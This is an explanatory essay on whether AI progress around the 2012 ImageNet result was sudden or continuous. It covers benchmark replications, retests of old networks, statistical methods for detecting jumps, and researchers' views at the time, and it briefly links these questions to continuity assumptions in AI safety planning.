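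Much of the drop came from how the team chose the photographs. They had shown candidates to online workers and recorded what share picked each one as an example of its category. When they matched these shares to those of the original photographs, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they took the candidates that workers picked most often, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The labels were correct in both cases.

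The matching, though careful, made the new test harder than intended. Only ten or so workers judged each candidate, so a mediocre photograph could get a high share by luck, and Flickr had many of them. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

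Rankings of network designs have also stayed the same under much larger changes of data. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. That probably depends on having as many labelled examples as ImageNet does. On Caltech-101, with 30 photographs per category, a network like AlexNet did worse than a much smaller one from 2009.

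### The digit network of 1989

In 1989 LeCun's group trained a convolutional network with 9,760 weights to read digits from American zip codes. It misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it as closely as he could. The original digits seemed to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same 16 by 16 pixels and made training and test sets of the same size as the originals. His copy misread 82 test digits. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days on the original workstation.

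He then added newer techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

| Change | Mistakes in 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 82 |
| Measure of error now usual for classification | 87 |
| Newer version of gradient descent, with a small penalty on large weights | 72 |
| Copies shifted by up to one pixel, longer training | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units, still longer training | 32 |

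The effects of the first two changes could be due to chance, which typically moves a count of about 80 mistakes by nine either way and occasionally by twice as much. With the new measure of error, the network learned all 7,291 training digits perfectly, but this did not improve its results on new digits. The shifted copies and dropout both reduce overfitting, and together they removed 40 mistakes. Karpathy judged each change by its effect on the test digits, so the last figure may be slightly too good.

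He also trained both the old and the improved versions on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many:

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Newer methods | 32 | 24 |

Better methods cut the mistakes by 61% with the small training set and by 56% with the large one. More data cut them by 34% with the old methods and by 25% with the new methods. Methods mattered more than data here, and each helped less when the other had already improved, as one would expect if both mainly reduced overfitting. The effect of computation is harder to separate, because the added digits and most of the later changes also required more training.

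The extra computation would still have been feasible in 1989. Training the improved network on the small set took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the old workstation. Karpathy thought that much further improvement would have required a larger network and therefore a better computer.

This kind of experiment shows what an old network could have done, but not why nobody got those results at the time. Karpathy chose his changes knowing which ones had worked for other people over 33 years. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many useless ideas and wait days for each result. Only evidence from the time can show whether anyone considered these changes or thought a better score was worth the effort.

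### The language model of 2003

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2021), Simeng Sun and Mohit Iyyer similarly took the neural language model that Bengio's group had described in 2003 and trained it on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They compared it with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which each word can draw directly on any earlier one.

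In the table, the last column divides up the whole fall in the logarithm of perplexity, from the 2003 model to the Transformer.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Perplexity | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 design, about its original size | 32 | 216.0 | – |
| 2003 design, much wider | 221 | 128.2 | 24% |
| Modernised, one layer | 123 | 52.8 | 41% |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 | 24% |
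| Transformer | 148 | 25.0 | 11% |

The modernised version of the 2003 model used rectified units, dropout, better training methods and more context. Its input was the previous 15 words plus a rough summary of the text before them, while the original used only the previous few words. With these changes and more layers, the old design closed almost nine tenths of the performance gap with the Transformer.

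Each change's share of the improvement depends on the order in which the changes are made, because some work only in combination. Sixteen layers helped only with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals can bypass the layer. Without them, perplexity was 660, three times that of the small 2003 model. Replacing Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, with ordinary gradient descent gave a perplexity of 418.5. Residual connections and Adam both date from the mid-2010s, so a faster computer alone would not have taken Bengio's group to 31.7. In the table, size alone accounts for at most the drop to 128.2.

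The modernised model also made poor use of distant text, a serious weakness not apparent from its score. It beat the Transformer when given fewer than about 20 words of context. But on LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on a long passage, it got 0.4% right and the Transformer got 30.6%. On similar passages without that requirement, it got 30.5% and the Transformer got 35.8%. How close the old design came to the Transformer thus depends heavily on the benchmark.

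### Data, methods and scale in later language models

More recent studies have applied the same approach to language models from after 2012. They test whether many small improvements add up to a smooth curve, but they don't measure progress in the earlier period.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model designs, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven collections of training text from the same years, in a larger version of Karpathy's two-by-two comparison. They measured each improvement by how much less computation a model needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the computation 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold, and the two effects were mostly independent.

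Data mattered more than methods here, the reverse of the result for the 1989 network. But the newer collections were better filtered as well as larger, whereas Karpathy had only added more digits of the same kind. Patel and Han also warn that their models were small. Many design changes of those years were meant to keep very large networks from failing during training, and a small experiment does not measure that benefit.

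Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most of the improvements they tested each saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over a long short-term memory network, but using the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Networks of this older type had done well on TIMIT and in the handwriting contests.

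By contrast, the gain from switching from that older type of network to Transformers grew as the target score improved. The older network needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to this switch and to a better balance between network size and amount of text. They conclude that progress came in more sudden jumps than smooth trends suggest.

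Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolates from small experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much computation. Gundlach and his co-authors acknowledge that careful tuning might have helped the older networks more, since few people have worked out how best to enlarge them. The same problem affects any retest of an abandoned design.

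If they are right about scale, a small benchmark can rank methods correctly but give little idea of how much their results will differ on a large one. It can even rank them in the wrong order. Karpathy tried a miniature Transformer on the 1989 task, and it couldn't match the convolutional network. Convolutional networks may have had a similar disadvantage on the small photograph collections of the 2000s. None of these studies tested this by retraining a convolutional design from the 2000s on ImageNet.

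## Reconstructed state-of-the-art curves and tests for jumps

Without results from a 2000s convolutional network retrained on ImageNet, researchers have to judge how sudden the 2012 result was from the scores published at the time. They usually reconstruct the state-of-the-art curve, measure how fast it had been falling, and calculate how many years ahead of that trend the new score arrived.

### Measuring a jump in years

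AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies this approach to 38 trends, from the size of ships to the power of explosives. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly. In its worked example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early.

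In general, the number of years is

D = (f(new) − f(last)) / r − Δt

where f is the chosen scale, r is the earlier rate of progress on that scale, and Δt is the time since the last record.

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers decide by eye where the latest trend began, assume it is linear or exponential unless it clearly isn't, and set r to the average rate between its first and last points. They require at least two earlier records. A result ten years ahead of the trend counts as a moderate discontinuity and one a hundred years ahead as a large one. A researcher then calls the discontinuity robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful.

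The formula subtracts Δt, so a jump worth a century of progress scores zero if it comes after a century without any. So results on a benchmark that researchers neglected for years can improve a lot in one step without showing a discontinuity.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the 2012 winner's top-5 error about three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on the scale. The arithmetic is as follows:

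| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| Inverse of error (pictures per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

In the top row, 9.4 points is 3.9 years of progress at 2.4 points a year, and subtracting the year that had passed leaves 2.9 years. On the logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal percentage cuts in error. The inverse scale gives even more weight to gains made when error is already low. AI Impacts found these two scales more plausible than raw error, since cutting error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

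None of the results reaches ten years, so AI Impacts did not count AlexNet as a discontinuity. It could not have been one on raw error, because even a perfect program in 2012 would have gained only 25.8 points, or 9.75 years ahead. The winner would have needed an error of 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the inverse scale to reach ten years.

The earlier trend also consists of a single drop of 2.4 points, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before 2012 is "entirely ambiguous". On raw error, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead of the trend if the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 26.8%, one point worse than it did, and 1.5 years ahead if the rate had been 24.8%.

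The organisers also changed the test, replacing 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They considered the results comparable because the dataset stayed about the same size. But the Xerox group that won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% had one of 27.1% in 2012, so the new pictures may have been slightly harder.

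The successive best errors on the 2010 test pictures (28.2%, 25.7% and the Toronto network's 17.0%) put the network 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead of the trend on the three scales, a little less than in the contest. The changes in categories therefore probably matter less than how short the trend is.

Even a longer trend would have been wrong for judging neural networks, because both earlier winners used hand-engineered features. The calculation shows how long those methods would have needed to reach 16.4% at their old pace. In the hypothetical example of two rival camps, the same calculation puts year five's best score five years ahead of trend, even though the neural networks were exactly on their own trend.

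Measuring jumps in neural results alone requires enough results. On TIMIT's core test set, the neural error was 26.1% in 1991, 24.6% in 2008 and about 21.8% in 2009. This puts the 2009 network about 31 years ahead of the neural trend, a far larger jump than AlexNet's. Adding the 2006 Brno system, with an estimated error of 22.6%, reduces the jump to less than half a year.

### A leap or a bend

Later ImageNet results can help show whether 2012 brought a one-time drop in the error rate or a lasting change in its trend, since the error rate should have kept falling faster than before only if the trend had changed. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers, and the 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

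| Year | Winning error (%) | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% |

In percentage points, 2012 has by far the largest fall. As a share of the remaining error, its fall was slightly smaller than the average over the next three years, which was 40% a year. A graph of raw error therefore shows a leap followed by a slowdown, and a logarithmic graph shows a bend in 2012 followed by a fairly straight, steep line. (The decline slowed after 2015, to about 21% a year, and the winning error in 2017 was 2.25%.)

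A crossover would produce such a bend, but so would a new method that everyone copied. The number of teams with a classification score rose from six in 2012 to 18 in 2013, and half of the 18 beat the 2012 winning score of 16.4%.

If the bend came only from a crossover, neural networks should already have been improving at the later rate before 2012. Extending a 40% annual fall in error backwards from AlexNet gives an error of 27% in 2011, 45% in 2010, 75% in 2009 and more than 100% in 2008, which is impossible. On a logarithmic scale, neural networks' improvement must therefore have sped up not long before 2012. On a different scale, however, a long, steady decline in error looks possible.

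### The size of record improvements

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied many more benchmarks. They took 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021, from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. They first looked at speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because popular games have dozens of records each, while the longest benchmark series had only 14. Speedrunning improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate, and they fitted the same pattern to machine learning.

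They converted each error rate R into log odds, L = log(R/(1 − R)), which can take any value and so has no floor at zero error or ceiling at 100%. They then modelled the size of the improvement that follows record number t:

log(Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + ε

Here α is the typical size of a benchmark's first improvement (as a logarithm), β is how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is chance variation. The average β was about −0.57, so the size of a benchmark's t-th improvement is roughly proportional to t^(−0.57). The second improvement is typically about two thirds as large as the first, and the tenth about a quarter as large. With the average α, a first improvement typically reduces an error of 20% to 16.8%.

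To test the model, they left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the rest. The predictions were off by 10.6% on average, compared with 16.9% for always predicting no improvement. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially was off by 10.8%, which was too close to tell which form of decline was right.

Individual improvements vary widely around the curve. About 2% of the predictions were off by a factor of 7.4 or more, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that at most one improvement in fifty is ten times the expected size.

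AlexNet's improvement would have been large under the model, but not extreme. In log odds, the winning ImageNet error improved by 0.12 in 2011 and 0.57 in 2012, and the 2012 gain was about four times the model's typical second improvement of about 0.14. Given the spread that Erdil and Sevilla found, about one improvement in ten should be at least that far above the curve.

Extending ImageNet's later progress backward also gives a different result in log odds. On this scale, a straight line through the 2012 and 2015 results gives a neural error of about 85% in 2006 and reaches random guessing around 2000. An error of 85% for a 2006 network is hard to rule out without running one. On a logarithmic scale, the same scores made an earlier acceleration look unavoidable, but in log odds they are compatible with several years of steady progress.

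The study has two limitations as a test for jumps. The model counts records, not years, so it treats five records in one month the same as five records in a decade. It also leaves out what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, in which slow progress suddenly switches to fast progress. They noticed some in speedrunning, but too few to model. A bend in the neural curve around 2010 would be a trend break.

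### The shape of progress over time

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same website but looked at the shapes of the curves. They took benchmarks in computer vision and language with at least five records spread over at least a year, which gave them 1,079 series of scores from 654 benchmarks. They stretched every series to the same length and height, and a clustering program sorted them into three groups:

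| Shape | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts. The same series can fit both this description and Erdil and Sevilla's, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a benchmark's record error falls by a tenth in 2014, again in 2018, and then three times in 2019. Each improvement is of ordinary size, so none would stand out in a model of record sizes. Plotted against time, however, the series is nearly flat for years and then drops steeply.

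The stretching also hides how large a burst was, because a benchmark that improved by one point in total reaches the same height as one that improved by 40. Where a benchmark had no new results, the researchers carried the old record forward, so a test that everyone ignored for three years looks the same as one that people tried and failed to improve on. Ott and colleagues note that stagnation can come from a lack of interest as well as a lack of technical progress.

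Missing records also make progress look more sudden. If the website lacks the middle of three scores, two small improvements look like one large one. To estimate how many records were missing, the team read 365 randomly chosen papers that introduced or cited 20 benchmark datasets and found that 14 contained new record results. From this they estimated that the website had about a third of all records. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half. Erdil and Sevilla used the same website and presumably had the same gaps.

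Neither study can show what happened when neural networks overtook other methods. Ott's data nominally start in 2008, but the number of benchmarks began to rise only in 2013, and most of the growth came later. By then neural networks held most of the records in vision, so a new record usually meant that one network had beaten another. Ott's team even uses ImageNet as its example of continuous growth, probably because most of the ImageNet results date from after AlexNet. The studies are useful for estimating how uneven neural progress was after 2013, but applying them to earlier years assumes that a few small groups with little computing power progressed in the same way as a large, well-funded field.

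### Incentives to stop at the record

A smooth state-of-the-art curve may also partly reflect when researchers choose to stop improving their networks. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. He considers it a relatively large advance, and removing it from later networks would greatly harm them. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks its developers probably stopped improving their network once it held the record. Other people then achieved the rest of the gain in later papers, so one large advance appears on the curve as several small steps.

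He allows for exceptions when beating the record by a wide margin is easy, and gives ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner, as an example. In reply to his post, one reader agreed that the incentive adds points to the curve but doubted that it prevents real discontinuities. Another argued that the first key inventions in a technology tend to be more abrupt than later refinements, and gave the example of early aeroplanes and today's airliners.

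Greenblatt's argument applies mainly to methods already close to the record. It fits the MNIST records that beat their predecessors by three or four test digits, though selection on the test set would produce the same pattern. Developers whose neural network was well behind the best hand-engineered system could not stop at a small improvement on the record, and they may never have published their scores. The incentive that smooths the curve for leading methods could therefore make a crossover look more abrupt.

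Contests with hidden test sets also weaken the incentive to stop just ahead of the best previous result, because entrants don't know what score they need. Krizhevsky's team could not have deliberately stopped at 26%, just ahead of the Tokyo team. This difference in rules may explain some of the contrast between the 2012 drop and the small steps on public benchmarks.

### Use in reports on AI safety

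These studies now inform expectations about future AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind base their plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. If that holds, developers can test safety measures on each generation of systems and find flaws before the next arrives. The assumption does not concern the pace of progress over calendar time, which could still speed up greatly if AI systems took over much of the research.

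They argue, citing AI Impacts, that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a century of progress at the previous rate. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so such events should be rarer in technology generally. In the same collection, the ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

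The DeepMind researchers accept that this base rate may not apply after a paradigm change, and that a radically different training technique could be a discontinuous improvement on current ones. The move from hand-engineered features to deep networks was arguably such a change. AlexNet's low score of three to six years is weak evidence that progress stays continuous through one, because the score is based on a two-year trend. The researchers also point out that smooth progress can look sudden when results are few and widely spaced.

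The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), citing Erdil and Sevilla, says that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out. It calls the evidence suggestive at best and research on the question "highly limited". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that overall performance improves steadily but particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

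### What a proper neural curve would need

A proper neural curve would draw on every dated neural result on a benchmark, including those that lost to other methods and those published only in theses, technical reports or contest entries. All the scores would need the same test set and scoring rule, and networks with and without distorted copies of training examples or averaging would need separate curves. Otherwise, the curve could exaggerate jumps, as inconsistent counting of silences did on TIMIT.

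It would also need more points. If yearly scores scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation of σ, the uncertainty in the slope estimated from n of them is

σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

If scores scatter by one percentage point around the trend, two scores a year apart give the yearly rate of improvement to within about 1.4 points, which is more than half of ImageNet's rate of 2.4 points. Five yearly scores give it to within 0.3 points. The analyst should choose the scale and the threshold for a jump before looking at the result, since AlexNet's lead is twice as large when measured in inverse error as in raw error.

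For ImageNet, the old scores don't exist, so someone would have to create them. One could take the best convolutional designs from, say, 1998, 2003, 2006, 2009 and 2011 and train each on the 2012 photographs several times from different random starts. One would train each design with two computing budgets, one that a laboratory could have afforded in the design's year and one equal to AlexNet's. The low-budget scores would show how well neural networks would have done in each of those years. The high-budget scores would show how much of the improvement came from the designs, and the gap between the two curves would show how much came from hardware.

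If the low-budget curve fell smoothly to AlexNet's error, the 2012 jump would have been only a crossover, but if it stayed high until 2011, neural networks really did improve suddenly. The computation would cost little today. As in other retests, the harder part would be tuning the old designs well without tricks that nobody knew at the time.

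## What researchers at the time made of the small-benchmark results

Retraining a network from 2006 could show what neural networks could do then, but not why their published results persuaded so few people. Most of the evidence on that comes from researchers who wrote or spoke about it years later. Their memories can be checked against a few documents from before 2012.

### The toy-dataset objection

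Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley and one of the sceptics, recalled in 2017 that mainstream vision researchers had regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets" and had not believed that neural networks could compete with the features they designed by hand. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber had kept working on networks, but much of the effort went into unsupervised methods, which had little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. Malik told Hinton that only results on real-world datasets would convince vision researchers. He likes to think that this conversation helped inspire the 2012 ImageNet entry.

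The sceptics could reasonably conclude that good scores on digits were little evidence of how well networks would recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Networks trailed SIFT-based systems on Caltech-101, and their error on NORB rose steeply when the toys had cluttered backgrounds.

Malik's advice was hard to follow, though. By his own account, Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC, another set of web photographs that vision researchers used, had too little training data for large networks. Networks therefore did well mainly on datasets that vision researchers dismissed. ImageNet was probably the first dataset that vision researchers respected and that was large enough for networks to do well on.

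Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton accepted much of the objection. They wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that small datasets were good enough for simple recognition tasks, but that programs needed far larger training sets to recognize objects in realistic settings because those objects vary so much. Both camps agreed that small benchmarks were not enough, but disagreed about how networks would perform with more data.

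### The rejected paper

Krizhevsky and his co-authors give the neural network researchers' side in the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper. They recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it relied on neural networks and so gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". They also write that most vision researchers assumed a network could never learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone.

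According to the prologue, the reviewers wanted to learn how to build a vision system, and a designer learns little about that from a network that finds its own features. A lower error rate would not have answered this objection, and someone who held it could have accepted every neural result on MNIST and NORB and still considered the work uninteresting.

The story is second-hand, and Krizhevsky and his co-authors neither name the paper nor quote the reviews. They date both the rejection and their own ImageNet win to "four years ago", so the rejection probably happened around 2012. It is better evidence of what some reviewers thought than of a general ban on neural networks at vision conferences. CVPR, which Schmidhuber calls the leading vision conference, published LeCun's NORB paper in 2004, and Cireşan's group presented its committees of convolutional networks there in 2012.

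The prologue also attributes the networks' earlier disappointing results to too little labelled data and computing power. If that is right, the sceptics were roughly correct about the networks they had seen, but wrong to assume that the same approach would still fail with a much larger dataset and faster computers.

### The dispute over 2011

Schmidhuber dates the change earlier. He lists four contests that his group's convolutional networks won between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and detecting cancer in medical images. He writes that these wins attracted great interest from industry, and that a reviewer had already called the group's 2010 MNIST result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". He considers the ImageNet winner a similar network that arrived later, and thinks the only really important step was to speed up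 known methods with graphics processors.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in their 2015 review that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber quotes the line in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. Both accounts can be mostly true, because Schmidhuber describes what networks had achieved, while the review describes what most researchers believed. None of the four contests involved sorting everyday photographs into many categories, so a vision researcher could have known about all of them and still shared Malik's doubts.

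The two sides also disagree about credit. Schmidhuber objects that the ImageNet paper used rectified units and dropout without citing what he considers their origins, Kunihiko Fukushima's work in 1969 and Stephen Hanson's in 1990. He also says it did not cite Fukushima for the basic convolutional design. The 2017 reprint does cite Fukushima for that design, and it compares its use of two graphics cards to the "columnar" networks of Cireşan's group. It cites a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton for rectified units and work by Hinton's own group for dropout. In the epilogue, Krizhevsky and his co-authors give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, but call Fei-Fei Li's labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

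The origins of a technique can be hard to establish, even for someone who has studied them closely. In his critique, Schmidhuber called Juyang Weng the pioneer of max-pooling, but in his later history he cited an earlier use, in a 1990 speech recogniser by Yamaguchi and colleagues.

The dispute over who deserves credit is partly about what caused the breakthrough. Schmidhuber argues that faster training made the difference, which would date the breakthrough to 2010 or 2011, when his group ran its networks on graphics cards. If large labelled datasets mattered most, it could hardly have come before ImageNet.

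### Interviews and publication counts

For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) drew on 45 interviews with people in universities, companies and government. They also searched for keywords related to five approaches to AI in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They used a statistical program to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed. Publication on neural networks surged in 2013, while publication on the other approaches stayed flat even though the field was growing.

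Koch and Peterson argue that accuracy alone could not settle which method was best in the 1990s and 2000s, because the main ones were all reasonably competitive. This fits the record on MNIST, where a support vector machine matched the best network's 0.42% error. Researchers therefore also considered other qualities, and given a tie, many people would choose the method they understood better. Support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees, and the theory behind them favoured simple models. Neural networks took a lot of trial and error to train, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

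Koch and Peterson also report that a state-of-the-art score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major machine-learning venues. That makes it more likely that neural network results went unpublished while other methods were ahead, but Koch and Peterson have no count of rejected papers.

The surge in 2013 suggests that most researchers responded to the headline result and not to the earlier gains on small benchmarks. However, the 14 venues include no specialist conferences on speech or handwriting, so the count would miss much of the early work on TIMIT and the handwriting contests. Interest in those fields may have grown more gradually than the figures show.

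Neural networks had not disappeared from science in general. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, compared 106,278 publications on neural networks and related methods with 65,522 on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The first group had clearly led in citations since the mid-1990s. But the comparison leaves out support vector machines, the networks' main rivals on benchmarks, and the search covered every field in a large index, including work by engineers who used small networks as a routine tool.

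For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 people about language research between November 2022 and May 2023. They found participants partly through recommendations from earlier ones and used citation counts mainly to check the interviews. Some participants complained that funders had neglected ideas that did not immediately score well, which Gururaja and colleagues link to a "recession of neural networks until 2011". Others thought benchmarks had helped the field by letting people compare methods directly.

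The complaint is plausible for language models, since the value of Bengio's design on the Penn Treebank appeared only when someone averaged it with an n-gram model, but it is a passing remark in a study of the field's whole history. About 18 of the participants were academics, and only around six of those were late in their careers. The study also required at least three publications, which excluded anyone who had given up on neural networks and left before publishing that much.

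In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) suggests that benchmarks in general calm disputes about theory by giving everyone the same score to improve, and that researchers then come to expect steady, small gains. If he is right, a sudden drop in error like that of 2012 would surprise anyone with that expectation, even if one group of methods had been improving quickly for years. His paper is a commentary that proposes hypotheses but doesn't test them with data.

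Campolo adds that this works best when researchers accept a single benchmark, and that scores cannot explain why a field chooses one benchmark over another. Vision researchers and neural network researchers had not agreed on a benchmark before ImageNet, so a new MNIST record could not settle an argument with people who thought MNIST was a toy problem.

Careers also changed slowly. Bao, Lu and Li (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, 2026) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before the ImageNet result. Successful scientists and members of established teams were slower to take up deep learning. Scientists who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more but had less impact after 2012. Bao and colleagues describe the shift as largely unanticipated, though their data cannot show that directly, since a scientist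 might have seen the change coming and still decided that retraining was not worth it.

### Memory and hindsight

Nearly all of this testimony dates from after 2012, and it often comes from people with something at stake. Krizhevsky's team had won, and Schmidhuber wants recognition for winning earlier. Malik is more convincing on the sceptics' views because he admits he was wrong, but he may remember the old consensus as firmer than it was because that makes his change of mind more striking.

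Later accounts of the 2012 ImageNet result differ on the details. Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival of neural networks. One of them, a vision researcher, described in 2018 how the result stunned a packed room at a conference in October 2012. He put the best rival's error at 27.03% instead of 26.2%, the winner's at 17% instead of 15.3%, and the network's size at 100 million weights instead of 60 million. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* dates the result to 2011.

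The French researcher and Malik both recall people at the conference doubting that the method would work for object detection, in which a program must also find where things are in a picture. They are less likely to have misremembered this than a number. Malik says that others wondered whether anyone could reproduce the ten-point win on a respected benchmark, and that it took a year or two of further experiments to remove these doubts.

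Hindsight can also make progress look more orderly. In slides from June 2013, LeCun (2013) gave a timeline of object recognition in which hand-designed features are followed by partly pretrained convolutional networks in 2009 and 2010, and then by fully supervised ones in 2012. The timeline is a fair history of LeCun's own line of work, but it doesn't reliably show which methods performed best at the time. On Caltech-101, SIFT-based systems were still ahead in both 2009 and 2010.

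### Predictions from before 2012

Documents written before the outcome was known are better evidence that someone could see the trend. In 2008, LeCun compared the histories of handwriting and image recognition for a workshop panel. He wrote that handwriting researchers had looked for good features from 1965 to 1990 and had begun to learn them from data around 1985. For image recognition, his first entry was "1965-2008: looking for features". The comparison implies that image recognition researchers were about to start learning features from data too. He listed "lots of data" among the things that had made handwriting recognition work, which fits what happened in 2012 quite well.

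DARPA was also interested, and in April 2009 it announced a programme called Deep Learning. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) quotes the agency's reasoning. Existing "shallow" methods, including support vector machines and two-layer networks, needed many labelled pictures to learn to recognise a horse and then had to start almost from scratch on cows. DARPA expected a deep system to form a general idea of four-legged mammals from unlabelled pictures and therefore need far fewer labels for cows.

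DARPA was right that deep networks would learn reusable features, as the later success of ImageNet-trained filters on Caltech-101 showed. But those filters were trained on over a million labelled photographs, and the agency had hoped to avoid needing so many labels. According to DARPA's 2020 account, the programme began in 2010 and supported researchers at Stanford, New York University and Montreal, among others. The early results had therefore persuaded at least one large funder, although DARPA often funds research that it knows may fail.

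Smaller documents show similar optimism. A $50,000 National Science Foundation grant to the University of California San Diego, starting in January 2010, funded a proposal to build on the successes of deep networks in vision and language by applying them to speech and other audio. The organisers of a 2010 NeurIPS workshop, *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, wrote that deep methods had "shown promise" in fields from vision to robotics. The workshop drew over 150 people and 30 papers, according to the announcement of the following year's event. The results were thus visible to machine-learning researchers well before 2012, though the workshop's attendees were not a representative sample of the whole field.

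None of these documents contains a prediction of an error rate or of a date by which networks would overtake hand-engineered features. They show that informed people expected deep networks to do well, but not that anyone had extrapolated from measured neural network results. Grant proposals and workshop announcements also tend to be optimistic, and similar ones must exist for methods that failed. The most specific forecast from the period, made by Lopes and Perdigão about TIMIT in 2011, was pessimistic and soon proved wrong.

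Much of the optimism also rested on unsupervised learning. Krizhevsky and colleagues left out unsupervised pretraining in 2012 to keep their experiments simple, but they still expected it to help. Their experiments also suggested that the results would improve if they simply waited for faster graphics processors and larger datasets, and this forecast proved more accurate. By 2015, according to their epilogue, better hardware, more layers and many technical advances had cut the error to about a third of what it had been.
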